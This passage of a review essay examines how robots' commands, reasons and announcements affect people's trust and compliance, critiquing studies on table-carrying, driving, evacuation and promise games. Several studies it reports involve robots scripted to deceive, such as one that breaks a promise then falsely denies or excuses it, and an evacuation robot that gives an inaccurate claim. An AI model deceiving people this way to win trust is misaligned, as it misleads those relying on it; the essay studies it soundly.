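Reusing the earlier group causes another problem. The researchers randomly assigned people to the three robots in the main experiment but recruited the follow-up groups separately. If the later volunteers happened to be more agreeable, or more experienced with this kind of job, the effect of those differences would be mistaken for an effect of the new sentences. If the 53 people in the original explanation group happened to be unusually stubborn, both follow-ups would look better than they should.

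The researchers conclude that commands are the most effective way for the robot to communicate its goal. The experiment supports the claim that commands work better than silence or "I think I know the best way," but not that they work better than the camera sentence. The command and camera groups differ by three people, and an exact test on the implied counts gives a p-value of about 0.24. A designer might still want the robot to give reasons, perhaps because people can object to a reason, and these numbers don't show that giving reasons would greatly reduce cooperation.

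### What participants doubted

Nikolaidis and colleagues inferred disbelief from what participants wrote when asked at the end to comment on the robot's behavior. They didn't ask whether participants believed the robot. Nor do they report how many doubted it, writing "many" in the abstract and "some" in the results. A count would have been possible, since Nikolaidis sorted the comments from an earlier experiment with the silent robot into eight types and gave the share of participants who made each.

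The published comments express more than one kind of doubt. Participants who heard "I think I know the best way" wrote that "he thinks that he knows better than me" and "he felt like he knew better than humans." Comments on the robot that said "I know the best way" included "HERB believed he knew the best way to do the task" and "the robot was wrong, which made me not trust it."

Someone who writes that HERB believed it knew the best way is accepting that HERB was sincere. The first comment may not express doubt, because the robot did say "I think I know," and "he thinks that he knows" could be a pointed paraphrase. "Better than me" sounds more like resentment at the robot for setting itself above its partner. "The robot was wrong" is a judgment of its competence, and this participant says outright that they lost trust in the robot because of it.

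The comment that comes closest to accusing the robot of bad faith is "maybe he was programmed to oppose me." Even that comment directs suspicion at whoever programmed the robot, and the same participant also said "maybe he knew a better way." The plainest remark about who decides, "he wanted to be in control," came from the command group, where everyone turned the table as the robot asked.

These few comments suggest that people mainly doubted that the robot was right, and that some disliked being told that it was. None of the commenters accused it of lying. The researchers describe them as questioning whether the robot was "truthful," a word that can refer to either a speaker's sincerity or the accuracy of what it says.

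One result in the thesis fits the idea that competence was the issue. Among the 43 people who worked with the silent robot in both halves of a session, people were more likely to follow the robot if they had rated it as more trustworthy beforehand, or if they were less confident in their own ability to complete the task. They seem to have weighed the robot's judgment against their own. If so, "I think I know the best way" invites that comparison without giving them any new reason to favor the robot's judgment.

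The comments on the camera sentence are quite different. Two participants took the robot's statement as a fact and reasoned from it. One had preferred the other way, "but that was before knowing that the robot had a forward facing camera." Another wrote that HERB "couldn't see if he moved backwards."

Some participants in the command group came up with their own reasons for the robot's command. One wrote that "it was easier for me to move than for him," and another that "it wanted to see the doorway." The second guess matches the researchers' reason for preferring that direction, though the robot in this group never mentioned its camera. People made similar guesses about the silent robot in the earlier experiment. Some thought it couldn't move backward, and others thought it wanted to face the door. A command may work partly because it lets people supply a reason they find sensible.

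Many of the participants who doubted the robot probably still turned the table its way. In the two groups whose comments the researchers cite as evidence of disbelief, 79% and 90% of participants switched to the robot's way, so if doubters were common, many of them must have switched too.

Nikolaidis and colleagues softened their claim about disbelief between versions of the paper. In the 2017 preprint, they wrote that participants "did not believe that the robot was truthful," and in the abstract they advised caution about telling people why a robot acts as it does. The camera sentence was then only an idea for future work, but they had tested it by the 2018 article. In that article, they changed "did not believe" to "questioned" and added to the abstract that people had doubts "when the robot did not provide sufficient explanation about its actions." This more or less narrowed their warning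 to giving poor reasons. The article's Carnegie Mellon web page still carries the older abstract, which lacks this qualification.

### Why the command did better

Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest several reasons why "I think I know the best way" did poorly. One is that participants couldn't check the claim, whereas drivers in a study of talking cars could see the obstacle the car mentioned. This is plausible, but participants couldn't check what HERB's camera could see either. They could, however, check whether the sentence about the camera made sense as a reason, and it did.

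The researchers also suggest that people found the vague sentence offensive because it claimed superior knowledge without backing it up. The comment "He felt like he knew better than humans" does sound a bit offended. But "I know the best way" makes the same claim less modestly and, if anything, did better, so either offense wasn't the main problem or it didn't stop people from clicking the button.

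The researchers' next explanation is that people may follow a robot more readily if it has an official role. They cite an experiment in which people followed an emergency guide robot during a simulated fire alarm, but they credit it to the wrong paper. The study that matches their description is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, in which all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it guide people badly a few minutes before.

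The paper they cite instead, *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004), contains evidence against the authority explanation. Participants did a sorting and assembly task with a human or robot partner that the researchers had labeled as their subordinate, peer or supervisor. People relied on robot supervisors no more than on peers or subordinates. Average reliance on a five-point scale was 4.41 for supervisors, 4.60 for peers and 4.51 for subordinates, and the difference wasn't significant. Participants also gave robot supervisors less credit for success and more of the blame for mistakes. An official title may help a robot in a smoke-filled building but not help much when it is assembling parts or carrying a table with someone.

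Finally, Nikolaidis and colleagues wonder whether HERB looked humanlike enough for people to trust its ability. Hinds and colleagues also tested appearance, and found that people relied on a humanlike robot about as much as on a machinelike one (4.60 versus 4.42, not significant). Every group in the table experiments dealt with the same robot in the same role, so its looks and lack of a title can't by themselves explain why one sentence worked better than another. At most they could explain why people were unwilling to accept a claim of expertise from this robot.

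A simpler explanation is that the command tells people which way to turn and the vague sentence doesn't. If so, the experiment has little to do with commands and explanations in general. The camera sentence fits this explanation quite well, since it also reveals the direction.

A problem with this explanation is that participants already knew which way the robot was trying to turn by the time it spoke. There were only two directions, and after each clash they saw which way it had tried to go. They could still have learned from the command that the robot was doing this on purpose and wasn't malfunctioning. The command also called for a response, since someone who hears "let's rotate the table clockwise" has to either go along or refuse. After hearing "I think I know the best way", they could reasonably wait to see what the robot does.

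The experiments can't separate these possibilities because no group heard a pure statement of intention, such as "I'm going to turn clockwise." This would name the direction and show that the robot meant to turn that way, without asking for anything or giving a reason. If it worked as well as the command, the request would matter little, but if it worked no better than "I think I know the best way," the request would be the likely cause of the command's advantage.

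Such a group would also have shown how people react when a robot announces a turn and then gives way. They might have trusted the robot more because they got what they wanted, or less because it hadn't done what it said it would.

They might also have learned to ignore it. In another of the thesis experiments, Nikolaidis had 58 people carry the table with a silent robot and then meet the robot in a hallway, where either the person or the robot had to step aside. Of those who had insisted on their own way at the table, 79% also refused to step aside in the hallway. One participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

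## Other experiments on commands, reasons and announced plans

No group in the table-carrying experiments heard the robot simply announce what it was about to do, but drivers in an earlier study heard something close to that. In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a 12-kilometer course in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The car braked by itself when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared.

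Before the car braked, one group of students heard a statement of intention, "Car is braking." Another group heard a reason, "Obstacle ahead," and a third heard both, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead." The remaining students heard no message.

Students who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst. They strayed over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for students who heard both the action and the reason. Students who heard only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", drove about as well as students who heard nothing. The claim in the paper's abstract that reasons improved driving is therefore true only in comparison with announcing the action alone.

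Koo and colleagues suggest that people who hear "Car is braking" leave the car in charge and pay less attention to steering, even though the car controls only the brakes. They also suggest that these drivers may be busy wondering why it is braking. Either explanation could be right, but the result is a little fragile. The researchers measured driving in six ways, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge count differed significantly. Its test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.011, which rises to about 0.065 when multiplied by six to allow for the six measures.

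Drivers also rated the car more highly when it gave a reason (24.3 versus 21.4, p < 0.05). The researchers treat this score as a measure of trust, but it combines ratings of how "intelligent," "helpful," "dominant" and "reliable" the car seemed, so it is closer to performance trust than to belief in what the car said. They also report that the combined message made drivers feel worse. However, they say that higher scores mean better feelings, and if so, their printed averages show the opposite.

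### Why a visible obstacle helps

A driver who hears "Obstacle ahead" can easily check the warning by looking at the road, without having to judge the car's sensors. Each time there is an obstacle, the driver has a little more reason to believe the next warning. The person carrying the table can't make the same kind of check because they can't see through the robot's camera.

"Obstacle ahead" also tells drivers where to look, which helps even those who never doubted the car. Koo and colleagues' experiment can't separate these two benefits. Separating them would require a car that gives accurate reasons the driver can't see, such as a stopped truck around the next bend.

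Their experiment also couldn't measure compliance, because the car braked whether or not the driver agreed.

The timing of an explanation seems to matter too. The University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* describes a study in which a car responded to events such as an approaching police vehicle or a swerving car. The car explained its plan before acting, explained afterward, gave no explanation, or asked for permission. Explanations increased trust only when they came before the action. This may be because someone who hears the reason beforehand can look for the police vehicle and judge whether the plan is sensible, while an explanation given afterward can sound more like an excuse.

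### Robots that announce their own part

A robot's announcement can also divide up the work. In *How Robot Verbal Feedback Can Improve Team Performance in Human-Robot Task Collaborations*, St. Clair and Matarić (2015) built a robot that planned what to say along with its share of a task. People worked with it one at a time in augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on real surroundings. According to Nikolaidis and colleagues, the robot could narrate its own actions ("I'll take care of X"), assign the person a role ("you handle X"), or express empathy ("Oh no" or "Great").

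The talking improved the team's performance and people's opinions of the task and the robot. That result is for the approach as a whole, so a designer can't tell from it how much "Great" contributed.

Nikolaidis and colleagues liken "you handle X" to their own commands and "I'll take care of X" to "I think I know the best way of doing the task." The second comparison seems wrong because "I'll take care of X", unlike "I think I know the best way", commits the robot to a specific job, which the person can then leave alone.

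Announcements can also do harm. In *The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication* (Lee, Paleja and colleagues, 2023), 42 people played a version of table-tennis doubles with a robot arm. A machine launched 30 balls per round, 14 of them into a shared area where either player could hit them. In half the rounds, the robot called "Mine" or "Got it" as soon as it detected a ball it would try to return. The person had about 0.6 seconds to decide whether to leave the ball to the robot.

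Teams scored worse when the robot made these calls (p = 0.037), and people felt less safe (p = 0.009). Trust didn't change significantly (p = 0.497), though it was much higher for a robot that played well than for one that played badly.

Lee and colleagues suspect that 0.6 seconds is too little time to follow a ball, take in a message and choose what to do. If so, the calls should hurt the score however well the robot plays. But they hardly affected it when the robot played well, and hurt it when the researchers made the robot mistime about half its strokes.

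Perhaps people believed the clumsy robot when it called for a ball. It successfully returned only 30% of balls in the shared area, compared with 65% for the skilled version, so any extra balls that people left to it would usually have lost the team a point. People did leave the robot somewhat more of the shared balls when it called for them, although the difference wasn't significant. "Mine" accurately described what the robot planned to do, but "Got it" also suggests that the robot will succeed, and the clumsy one usually missed.

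The players could call for balls too, and the robot always gave way when they did. They called for a median of 3 balls out of 30, and 45% of them never called. Some said there was no point, since the robot stopped anyway when they moved to intercept the ball.

Spoken guidance can help even when a task is urgent. *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025) describes tests of a robotic crash cart at a medical training event. The cart, a trolley of emergency supplies, guided healthcare workers to the items they needed during a resuscitation. Spoken guidance significantly reduced mental demand and effort compared with an ordinary cart. The cart tells workers where to find an item, which they need to know and can check by looking, whereas a table-tennis player who hears a robot say "Mine" can't find out whether it will return the ball until it's too late to help.

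### Reasons that help people know when to refuse

In the table-carrying experiments, the robot's way was always better by the researchers' standard, so they counted it as a success when people switched to it. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested explanations from a robot that was sometimes wrong.

They recruited 160 people online and analyzed data from 140. Each participant carried out three simulated missions to search eight buildings in a town. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died, and the team had to start searching the town again from the beginning.

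Some participants had a robot that was always right. The others had one with a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so about one in six of its verdicts was wrong. The robot gave its verdict alone, added its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or reported what its sensors had detected. This robot filled in its explanations from the probabilities and readings in its own planner, whereas the table-carrying robot's sentences were hand-written.

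With the faulty robot, the averages were as follows.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence | Verdict and sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |

Both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure except compliance. The robot was wrong one time in six, so someone who always obeyed it would be right about 83% of the time. People who heard only the verdict did worse, so they were rejecting good advice as well as bad.

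Judging roughly from the averages, people who heard only verdicts seem to have followed about 78% of the correct ones and 57% of the wrong ones, while people who were also given a confidence figure seem to have followed about 96% and 28%. These estimates assume that the one-in-six error rate held for the decisions people actually faced, which may not be quite right, since a death sent them back to buildings they had already searched. Overall compliance rose by ten percentage points, which wasn't significant, so a researcher who looked only at compliance would have missed most of the explanations' effect.

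The explanations worked because, unlike "I know the best way", they contained information about when the robot might be wrong. When the camera missed a gunman, another sensor's reading might conflict with it, which lowered the robot's confidence. People who got the sensor readings could see that the microphone had picked up unfriendly voices while the camera had detected nobody. Each time they entered a building, people also found out whether the robot had been right, so they could learn how much to trust a statement like "78% confident".

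Explanations made no significant difference with the robot that was always right. People followed it 93% of the time when it gave only a verdict and 88% when it added its confidence.

The explanations also left people with some false impressions. Those who heard a confidence figure from the faulty robot felt they understood its decisions much better than those who heard only the verdict did (5.5 versus 3.7 out of 7). But a percentage doesn't show that the camera is broken, as Wang and colleagues point out, so it wouldn't help anyone repair the robot.

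### Where people resist direction

Everyone in the table experiment's command group turned the table as the robot asked. In Wang and colleagues' study, by the estimate above, people rejected more than a fifth of the faulty robot's correct verdicts when it gave no reason. The difference isn't very surprising, because the people in Wang and colleagues' study had seen their robot make mistakes that killed them, while the people with the table had never seen theirs fail and could give way with one click.

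People can also resist a robot that makes too many suggestions. *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) compared a silent robot partner with talking ones in a game. Teams with talking robots scored higher at almost every difficulty level, but frequent suggestions made the work more demanding and the team less efficient, because people had to stop and think about how to respond. One player thought the robot would help more if it listened and followed the player's commands.

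Giving a robot a title may not fix this. In the assembly experiment by Hinds, Roberts and Jones, people relied no more on a robot labeled as their supervisor than on one labeled as a peer. Politeness might help, but the word can mean different things. Koo and colleagues suggest that drivers may find "Car is braking" impolite, although it is accurate, because it doesn't help them know what to do. They didn't test a more courteous wording, but they did test adding a reason. Drivers who also heard the reason strayed over the road edge less than half as often as those who heard the announcement alone. The car never asked the driver to do anything, so the study doesn't show whether a reason would soften a command in the same way.

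Lee and colleagues had their table-tennis robot say the same words in a male voice to some people and a female voice to others. People rated the robot with the female voice as safer (p = 0.011). The researchers also suggest that the robot's calls made it seem capable of overriding the person, even though it gave way whenever a person claimed a ball. They recommend that fast robots avoid appearing to challenge people's autonomy.

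### Asking before acting

A robot can also state its intention as a question. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026), 32 people gave instructions to Tiago, a robot that fetched and placed objects they couldn't reach. A second robot, a talking head called Diego, gave Tiago scripted indirect requests so that every participant saw Tiago respond to the same ones.

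For half the participants, Tiago confirmed its interpretation of a request before acting, for example by asking whether the person wanted the test tube placed in the middle of the table. For the others, it acted without confirming. In each half, Tiago interpreted requests correctly for some people and misinterpreted them in plausible ways for others, such as by treating "Can you...?" as a question about its abilities. This made four groups of eight. Everyone did two tasks with pretend stakes: stocking a grocery shelf, and preparing an injection for a critically ill patient with a timer counting down beside them.

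Tiago's question is easier to check than anything else a robot said in these experiments, because it is about what the person meant. The person doesn't have to look for an obstacle or guess what a camera can see, and they can correct the robot before it moves.

Participants' sense of mutual understanding depended on whether Tiago understood them, and confirmation had no significant effect on it. The results for communication effort, which people rated from 1 to 5, are more interesting. The statistical model expresses these as log-odds, where a higher number means that people were more likely to give a high rating. Its estimates for the grocery task, compared with a robot that understood correctly and simply acted, work out as follows:

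| | Tiago understood | Tiago misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Acted without confirming | 0 | 3.9 |
| Confirmed first | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Confirmation therefore seems to add to people's effort when the robot is right and reduce it by a larger amount when the robot is wrong. That pattern fell just short of significance (p = 0.061), and with eight people in each group it could easily look different in a larger study. The evidence that misunderstandings increased people's effort is stronger (p = 0.016).

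Zhang and colleagues also report that confirming increased effort, and that it did so slightly less in the medical task, both with p < 0.001. These p-values are hard to believe because they depend on a standard error of 0.002, which is too small for thirty-two people using a five-point scale. Two other effects in the same model have the same standard error, while the rest range from about 0.8 to 1.9, and four identical values suggest that the software had trouble fitting the model. The groups also differed in more than confirmation, since the confirming robot described objects precisely while the other robot repeated the person's own wording.

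The interviews help explain why the stakes might matter. In the grocery task, people found confirmations of obvious requests tiresome, and one participant "just wanted to press a skip button." In the medical task, people welcomed them. One participant whose robot never confirmed requests started checking first, asking Tiago whether it knew where the 30 grams of powder was before requesting it. But six people said the stakes didn't affect how they felt, because they knew it was a simulation.

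The worst case was a robot that kept acting on its mistakes. One participant admitted to "getting a bit resentful" and didn't want the robot, Tiago, as a colleague. A designer could have the robot ask only when it is unsure or when a mistake would be serious, roughly as Zhang and colleagues recommend. The robot would then need to estimate reasonably well how likely it is to have misunderstood.

### When lights or movement are enough

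Speech may be unnecessary if people can understand a robot without it. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* with a wheeled robot that either flashed colored lights on its base or used a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which spoke, pointed and turned its head. After each message, people chose what they thought the robot had communicated. The researchers analyzed answers from 97 people who watched videos online and recruited another 139 who saw the robot in a Munich science museum.

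| Message | Lights: intended answer | Speech and gestures: intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request for attention | 39% | 85% |
| About to turn | 33% | 77% |
| Error | 77% | 91% |
| Path blocked | 77% | 54% |

The lights did worst at announcing a turn. They swept along the robot's side like a car's turn signal, but most people didn't read them that way. Red lights worked much better for signalling errors, since people already associate red with something being wrong. Schreiter and colleagues found that speech and gestures did significantly better than lights, but they conclude that lights are "equally effective" for states such as errors.

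The lights' better score for the blocked path is probably misleading. The robot said, "The way is blocked. Please clear the obstacle in front of me," and the researchers counted "an error occurred" as the right answer. The list had no option for a request for help, so someone who understood the message might have chosen "tried to get attention." The red light was also much the same as the one for an ordinary error, so people who saw it could tell that something was wrong, but not that they needed to move anything.

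Both methods did worse in the museum, where people gave the intended answer 35% of the time on average, compared with 65% online. The drop was larger for the lights, so a company that tests its robot's lights only on video may overestimate how well they work.

A robot can also signal by moving. In *Visual Proactivity*, Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026) had 30 people carry an object to one of four places, where a robot would meet them to take it. If the robot predicted that a person was heading somewhere inconvenient, it moved partway toward a closer place to suggest meeting there instead. It asked aloud only if the person kept going and it judged that the movement hadn't worked.

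In trials that ended at either of the two closer places, 54% of people's paths started toward a farther place and then changed course without the robot speaking. In 30%, the robot gave way and went to the person's goal, and in the other 16% it slowed down and asked. One participant first thought the robot was going to the wrong place, then realized that "it was guiding me by its movements."

That is good evidence that people can pick up a suggestion from movement, but it doesn't show that movement works better than speech, because no group heard the robot make the same suggestion aloud from the start. Bo and colleagues also give these shares only for the robot that made suggestions, so some people might have changed course without one. Trials with this robot took 8.3 seconds longer on average, so it is hard to accept the researchers' conclusion that it improved efficiency.

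The setup suited silent signals because the robot and the person started five meters apart, the robot moved slowly, and it only had to convey a direction. If the robot had needed to meet somewhere closer because its battery was low, it could not have conveyed that reason by changing course.

### How the studies compare

The studies differ in what people could check, whether the robot directed them, and what the researchers measured.

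| Study | Could people check the statement? | Did it tell them what to do? | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | Yes, by looking at the road | No | Performance: worst with the announcement alone |
| St. Clair and Matarić | Partly, by watching the robot | Sometimes | Performance and opinions of the robot: both improved |
| Lee and colleagues | Only after the robot's stroke | In effect, to leave the ball | Performance: fell; trust: no significant change |
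| Wang and colleagues | Yes, on entering the building | In effect, whether to wear gear | Performance and trust: rose with the faulty robot; compliance: no significant change |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, against their own intention | No, it asked them | Effort: rose when the robot misunderstood |
| Schreiter and colleagues | Partly, by watching the robot | Sometimes | Understanding: mostly better with speech and gestures |
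| Bo and colleagues | Yes, by watching the robot | It suggested a place | Compliance: many people changed course |

Koo, Lee, Wang and Zhang did not compare a command with a reason, so their experiments neither confirm nor contradict the command's advantage at the table. Their results do fit the idea that "I think I know the best way" did poorly because it told people so little. Like the camera sentence, the reasons that helped drivers and building searchers gave people a useful fact they didn't have.

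People seem to benefit most from being able to check a robot's statement when they can do so before acting, or when they get repeated chances to learn how reliable the robot is. The table-tennis players had neither advantage on any single ball, though they could learn over a round that the robot was clumsy.

Trust doesn't follow performance closely enough to be used as a measure of it. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, teams played worse when the robot called for balls, but trust barely changed. Drivers gave higher ratings to a car that gave reasons, even though "Obstacle ahead" by itself didn't improve their driving. Wang and colleagues' faulty robot made as many mistakes when it explained itself as when it didn't, yet people's trust in its ability rose by almost two points out of seven. They may have valued the robot for warning them when not to believe its verdicts.

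## Experiments on whether people believe a robot

Most of the experiments so far measured what people did after a robot spoke, or how they rated the robot, without asking whether they believed it. Even the doubts about "the best way" at the table come from a few written comments. In other experiments, researchers have asked people directly about a robot's claims, or have set up situations where people can lose something by relying on those claims.

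### A robot with leftover cookies

Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, asked 292 Americans to imagine that they are out walking when a stranger with a container of cookies starts talking to them. The stranger was either a person or a Nao, a small humanoid robot. In every version, the stranger says they have cookies left over from just having food with friends and offers one. In some versions, the stranger also offers $2 for eating it.

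Participants first chose whether to eat the cookie, then rated the stranger's intentions, and then rated from 1 to 7 how plausible it was that such a stranger "might have just eaten cookies with friends." The average plausibility rating was 5.45 for the person and 2.75 for the robot. Participants who found the story more plausible suspected fewer bad intentions, trusted the stranger more and were more likely to accept the cookie.

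Lebrun and colleagues call imagined hidden motives and risks *phantom costs*. The idea comes from research on how people deal with each other. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, from the Norwegian School of Economics, describes ten studies with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran, in which overly generous offers of high wages, cheap flights and free money put people off. People expect others to look after their own interests, so someone who pays them to eat a cookie seems to be hiding something. A reason can reduce the suspicion, even an unattractive one. The psychologist Andrew Vonasch told Scientific American that people were more willing to take a suspiciously cheap flight when they knew the seats were uncomfortable.

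The uncomfortable seats were a *sufficient* reason, meaning one good enough to account for the offer. Leftovers are a sufficient reason to give away a cookie, but not to add $2. An explanation must also be plausible, which depends on who gives it. Adding the $2 did not significantly change how plausible people found the leftovers story, but they rated it half as plausible when it came from a robot instead of a person. The robot's story was therefore implausible even as a reason for a free cookie, where it was sufficient.

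The table-carrying robot's sentence about its camera passes both tests because it explains the robot's preferred turn and is believable coming from a robot, though it would be very odd from a human mover. The cookie study also suggests that vigilant listeners judge a message's source and content together, since the same content became hard to believe when the source changed.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers measured plausibility but didn't manipulate it. Every robot told the same story, and some participants found it more plausible than others did. Those participants may have liked robots more, which would also have made them trust this one and take its cookie. People also rated the story after deciding about the cookie, so someone who had just refused the cookie had a reason to find the story silly. Comparing the robot with the person doesn't solve this, because they differ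 in much more than whether they eat. A better test would have the same robot give some people a believable reason, perhaps that the cookies were left over at the café where it works, and give others an unbelievable one. Lebrun and colleagues recommend varying plausibility this way.

They also report that people suspected the robot less than the person, and that plausibility mattered more for the robot. Their printed results don't support both claims. In their model, higher plausibility reduces suspicion (−0.75), and so does being a robot (−3.59), but the interaction is positive (0.47). If the −3.59 is for the robot, the positive interaction means plausibility mattered less for the robot than for the person. The model of who accepted the cookie has the same problem, and its interaction was no longer significant when the researchers put back nine outliers they had removed.

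The researchers expected implausible stories to be linked more strongly to lower moral trust than to lower performance trust, but the two links were about equally strong. They suggest that the word "reliable," which they counted under performance, also has a moral meaning. Another possibility is that some people who hear a robot claim to have eaten think it is lying, while others think it is broken.

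In an earlier study, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) had a person or a robot make the same offers in person and on a screen. People imagined about as many phantom costs with the robot as with the person. That is surprising if the robot's story was so much harder to believe, and suggests that something else about robots makes people less suspicious.

### A promise with money at stake

At the University of Pisa in 2019, 162 students played a game in which trusting a partner could cost them money. Each student chose whether to take a guaranteed €5 or stay in the game. If the student stayed in, the partner chose whether to roll a die.

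| | Student gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Student takes the safe money | €5 | €5 |
| Student stays in, partner doesn't roll | €0 | €14 |
| Student stays in, partner rolls | €12 with a 5/6 chance, otherwise €0 | €10 |

A roll earns the student €10 on average, so staying in pays off on average if the partner is more than 50% likely to roll. The partner earns more by not rolling. A student who ends up with nothing can't tell whether the partner refused to roll or rolled a losing number, so the partner can break a promise without the student knowing.

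Before the student chose, the partner gave a message that either promised to roll or made no promise. The partner was either the actress who had recorded the messages, a very lifelike female android called FACE that played her recordings, or a box that lit up and played them. The students knew that the android and the box made their own decisions and didn't choose at random.

Altogether, 80% of students stayed in with the android, 77% with the box and 60% with the actress, who had to keep her face blank and wear the android's hair and clothes. The promise made no significant difference with any of the three. The researchers then divided the students by how humanlike they had rated their partner. Among those who found the android very humanlike, 100% stayed in after a promise and 85% after an empty message. Among those who found the actress very humanlike, the figures were 86% and 53%. The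 box had no such effect.

The researchers explain this by people's dislike of lying. The partner loses nothing by breaking the promise, so the promise should reassure a student only if the student thinks the partner would feel bad about breaking it. People expect that of a human, and perhaps of an android that seems human to them, but not of a box.

This explanation is sensible, but the evidence that it applies to robots is very thin. The published percentages and p-values imply that the 100% and 85% were 10 of 10 students and 11 of 13, so the effect of the android's promise depends on two people. An exact test on those counts gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.31. The researchers report one-sided p-values of 0.097 from one test and 0.000 from another, and groups this small can't really produce the second. Among students who found the android less humanlike, a slightly higher share also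 seems to have stayed in when it made a promise (73% versus about 67%).

The students also rated the android after the game. Some may have decided that it was humanlike because they had just relied on it.

### When a robot breaks its promise

In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had 82 people play a tablet game against Echo, a Nao robot. Both players shot asteroids for points over ten one-minute rounds. Sometimes a player received a power-up that could either blast every asteroid on the screen or freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the participant's spaceship, but it froze the spaceship during that round.

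Echo then exclaimed to some participants that it had hit the wrong button, while to others it cheered, "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologized or denied having pressed the button. In the next round, the participant received a power-up and could take revenge by freezing Echo. This meant giving up points, since blasting asteroids earned about 90 on average and freezing Echo earned about 58.

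| People who froze Echo in the next round | Echo apologized | Echo denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Echo said it hit the wrong button | 14% | 29% |
| Echo cheered | 30% | 60% |

People were significantly more likely to take revenge if Echo had cheered or if it had denied what it did. The cheering no longer had an effect by their next power-up.

Participants also rated how much they agreed that "Echo lied to me" from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.56. Those who saw Echo cheer and then apologize gave an average of 6.50, while those who saw it cheer and then deny everything gave only 5.05, even though the denial was obviously false. In the apology, Echo said, "I promised I wouldn't, and I did," which made clear what had happened, whereas the denial left open the possibility of a malfunction. In this case, an accurate statement made a robot seem more dishonest than an inaccurate one did. However, people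 punished the robot more often when it denied everything, so they didn't necessarily prefer the denial.

Echo got the highest trust ratings when it blamed the wrong button and apologized (3.54 out of 7, compared with 2.73 when it blamed the button and denied responsibility, and 2.88 when it cheered and apologized). But the researchers had programmed Echo to freeze everyone, so the most trusted version of the robot had broken its promise and given a false reason for it. The participants had no way of knowing that the reason was false. Sebo and colleagues warn against deceiving people to repair trust, partly because research on people has found that a denial backfires if it later turns out to be a lie.

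No group played against a robot that kept its promise, or one that broke it and said nothing. The experiment therefore can't measure how much the broken promise reduced trust or how much of the lost trust an apology restored. It suggests, though, that the effect of an apology depends on what the robot is apologizing for. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) also finds that how a robot's awareness of its own failure affects trust depends on the type of failure.

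Twenty of Echo's opponents said they had made it a promise in return. Eighteen of the twenty never froze Echo, even though it had frozen them, compared with about half of the other participants.

### Reasons with no information in them

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested whether people would believe a robot again after watching it make a mistake. In a simulated office, a robot guided online participants to a meeting room but first led them in a figure eight around some cubicles. When an emergency began, a crowd ran toward one exit while the robot pointed toward another, and participants had to choose which way to go before time ran out.

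In four groups, the robot began, "Excuse me, would you like to follow me," and it also gave some groups a reason. These counts follow from the published percentages.

| What the robot said | People who followed it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 of 59 (12%) |
| The request alone | 13 of 59 (22%) |
| "...because I am a robot?" | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| "...because I am an emergency robot?" | 19 of 60 (32%) |
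| "...because I know the closest exit?" | 26 of 59 (44%) |

"Because I am a robot" is a *placebic explanation*, which has the form of a reason but tells the listener nothing new. Nayyar and colleagues took the idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, whose team found that people were more likely to grant a request that came with an empty reason. Nayyar's team concludes that a robot's explanations can influence people regardless of content.

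Their own results hardly support this. The effect of the empty reason is the difference between the request that included it and the plain request, which was two people. The other 10 percentage points between the silent robot and the plain request can't be due to a reason, because the plain request didn't give one. The silent group also came from an earlier experiment, so it may have differed in other ways. The claim to know the closest exit did significantly better than the plain request (p = 0.018), which suggests that people paid attention to what the robot said.

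The most persuasive sentence was inaccurate, because the two exits were equally far away, but people in a hurry had no time to check. A much longer explanation, in which the robot described its knowledge of the building and its use of a camera, persuaded about as many people (39% versus 42%) but added more than seven seconds to their escape.

Following the robot again is a poor measure of belief, and so are people's reports of what they did. Across the four groups that heard a message, 47% said they had used the robot's guidance, but only about 31% ended up at its exit. 38% believed that the robot would find an exit quickly.

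Meaningless explanations don't reliably increase trust in other machines either. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared meaningful and random explanations from a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Neither kind increased people's stated trust, and when the classifier was highly accurate, explanations reduced it.

A few researchers have asked whether people think the explanation itself is correct. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) found that users had more confidence in explanations that justified a robot's actions than in simpler ones. Combining several kinds of information in one larger explanation seemed to weaken the effect. An explanation with real content can still be false, and *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) found that deceptive systems that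 explained themselves convinced people more than honest systems did.

### Sounding unsure

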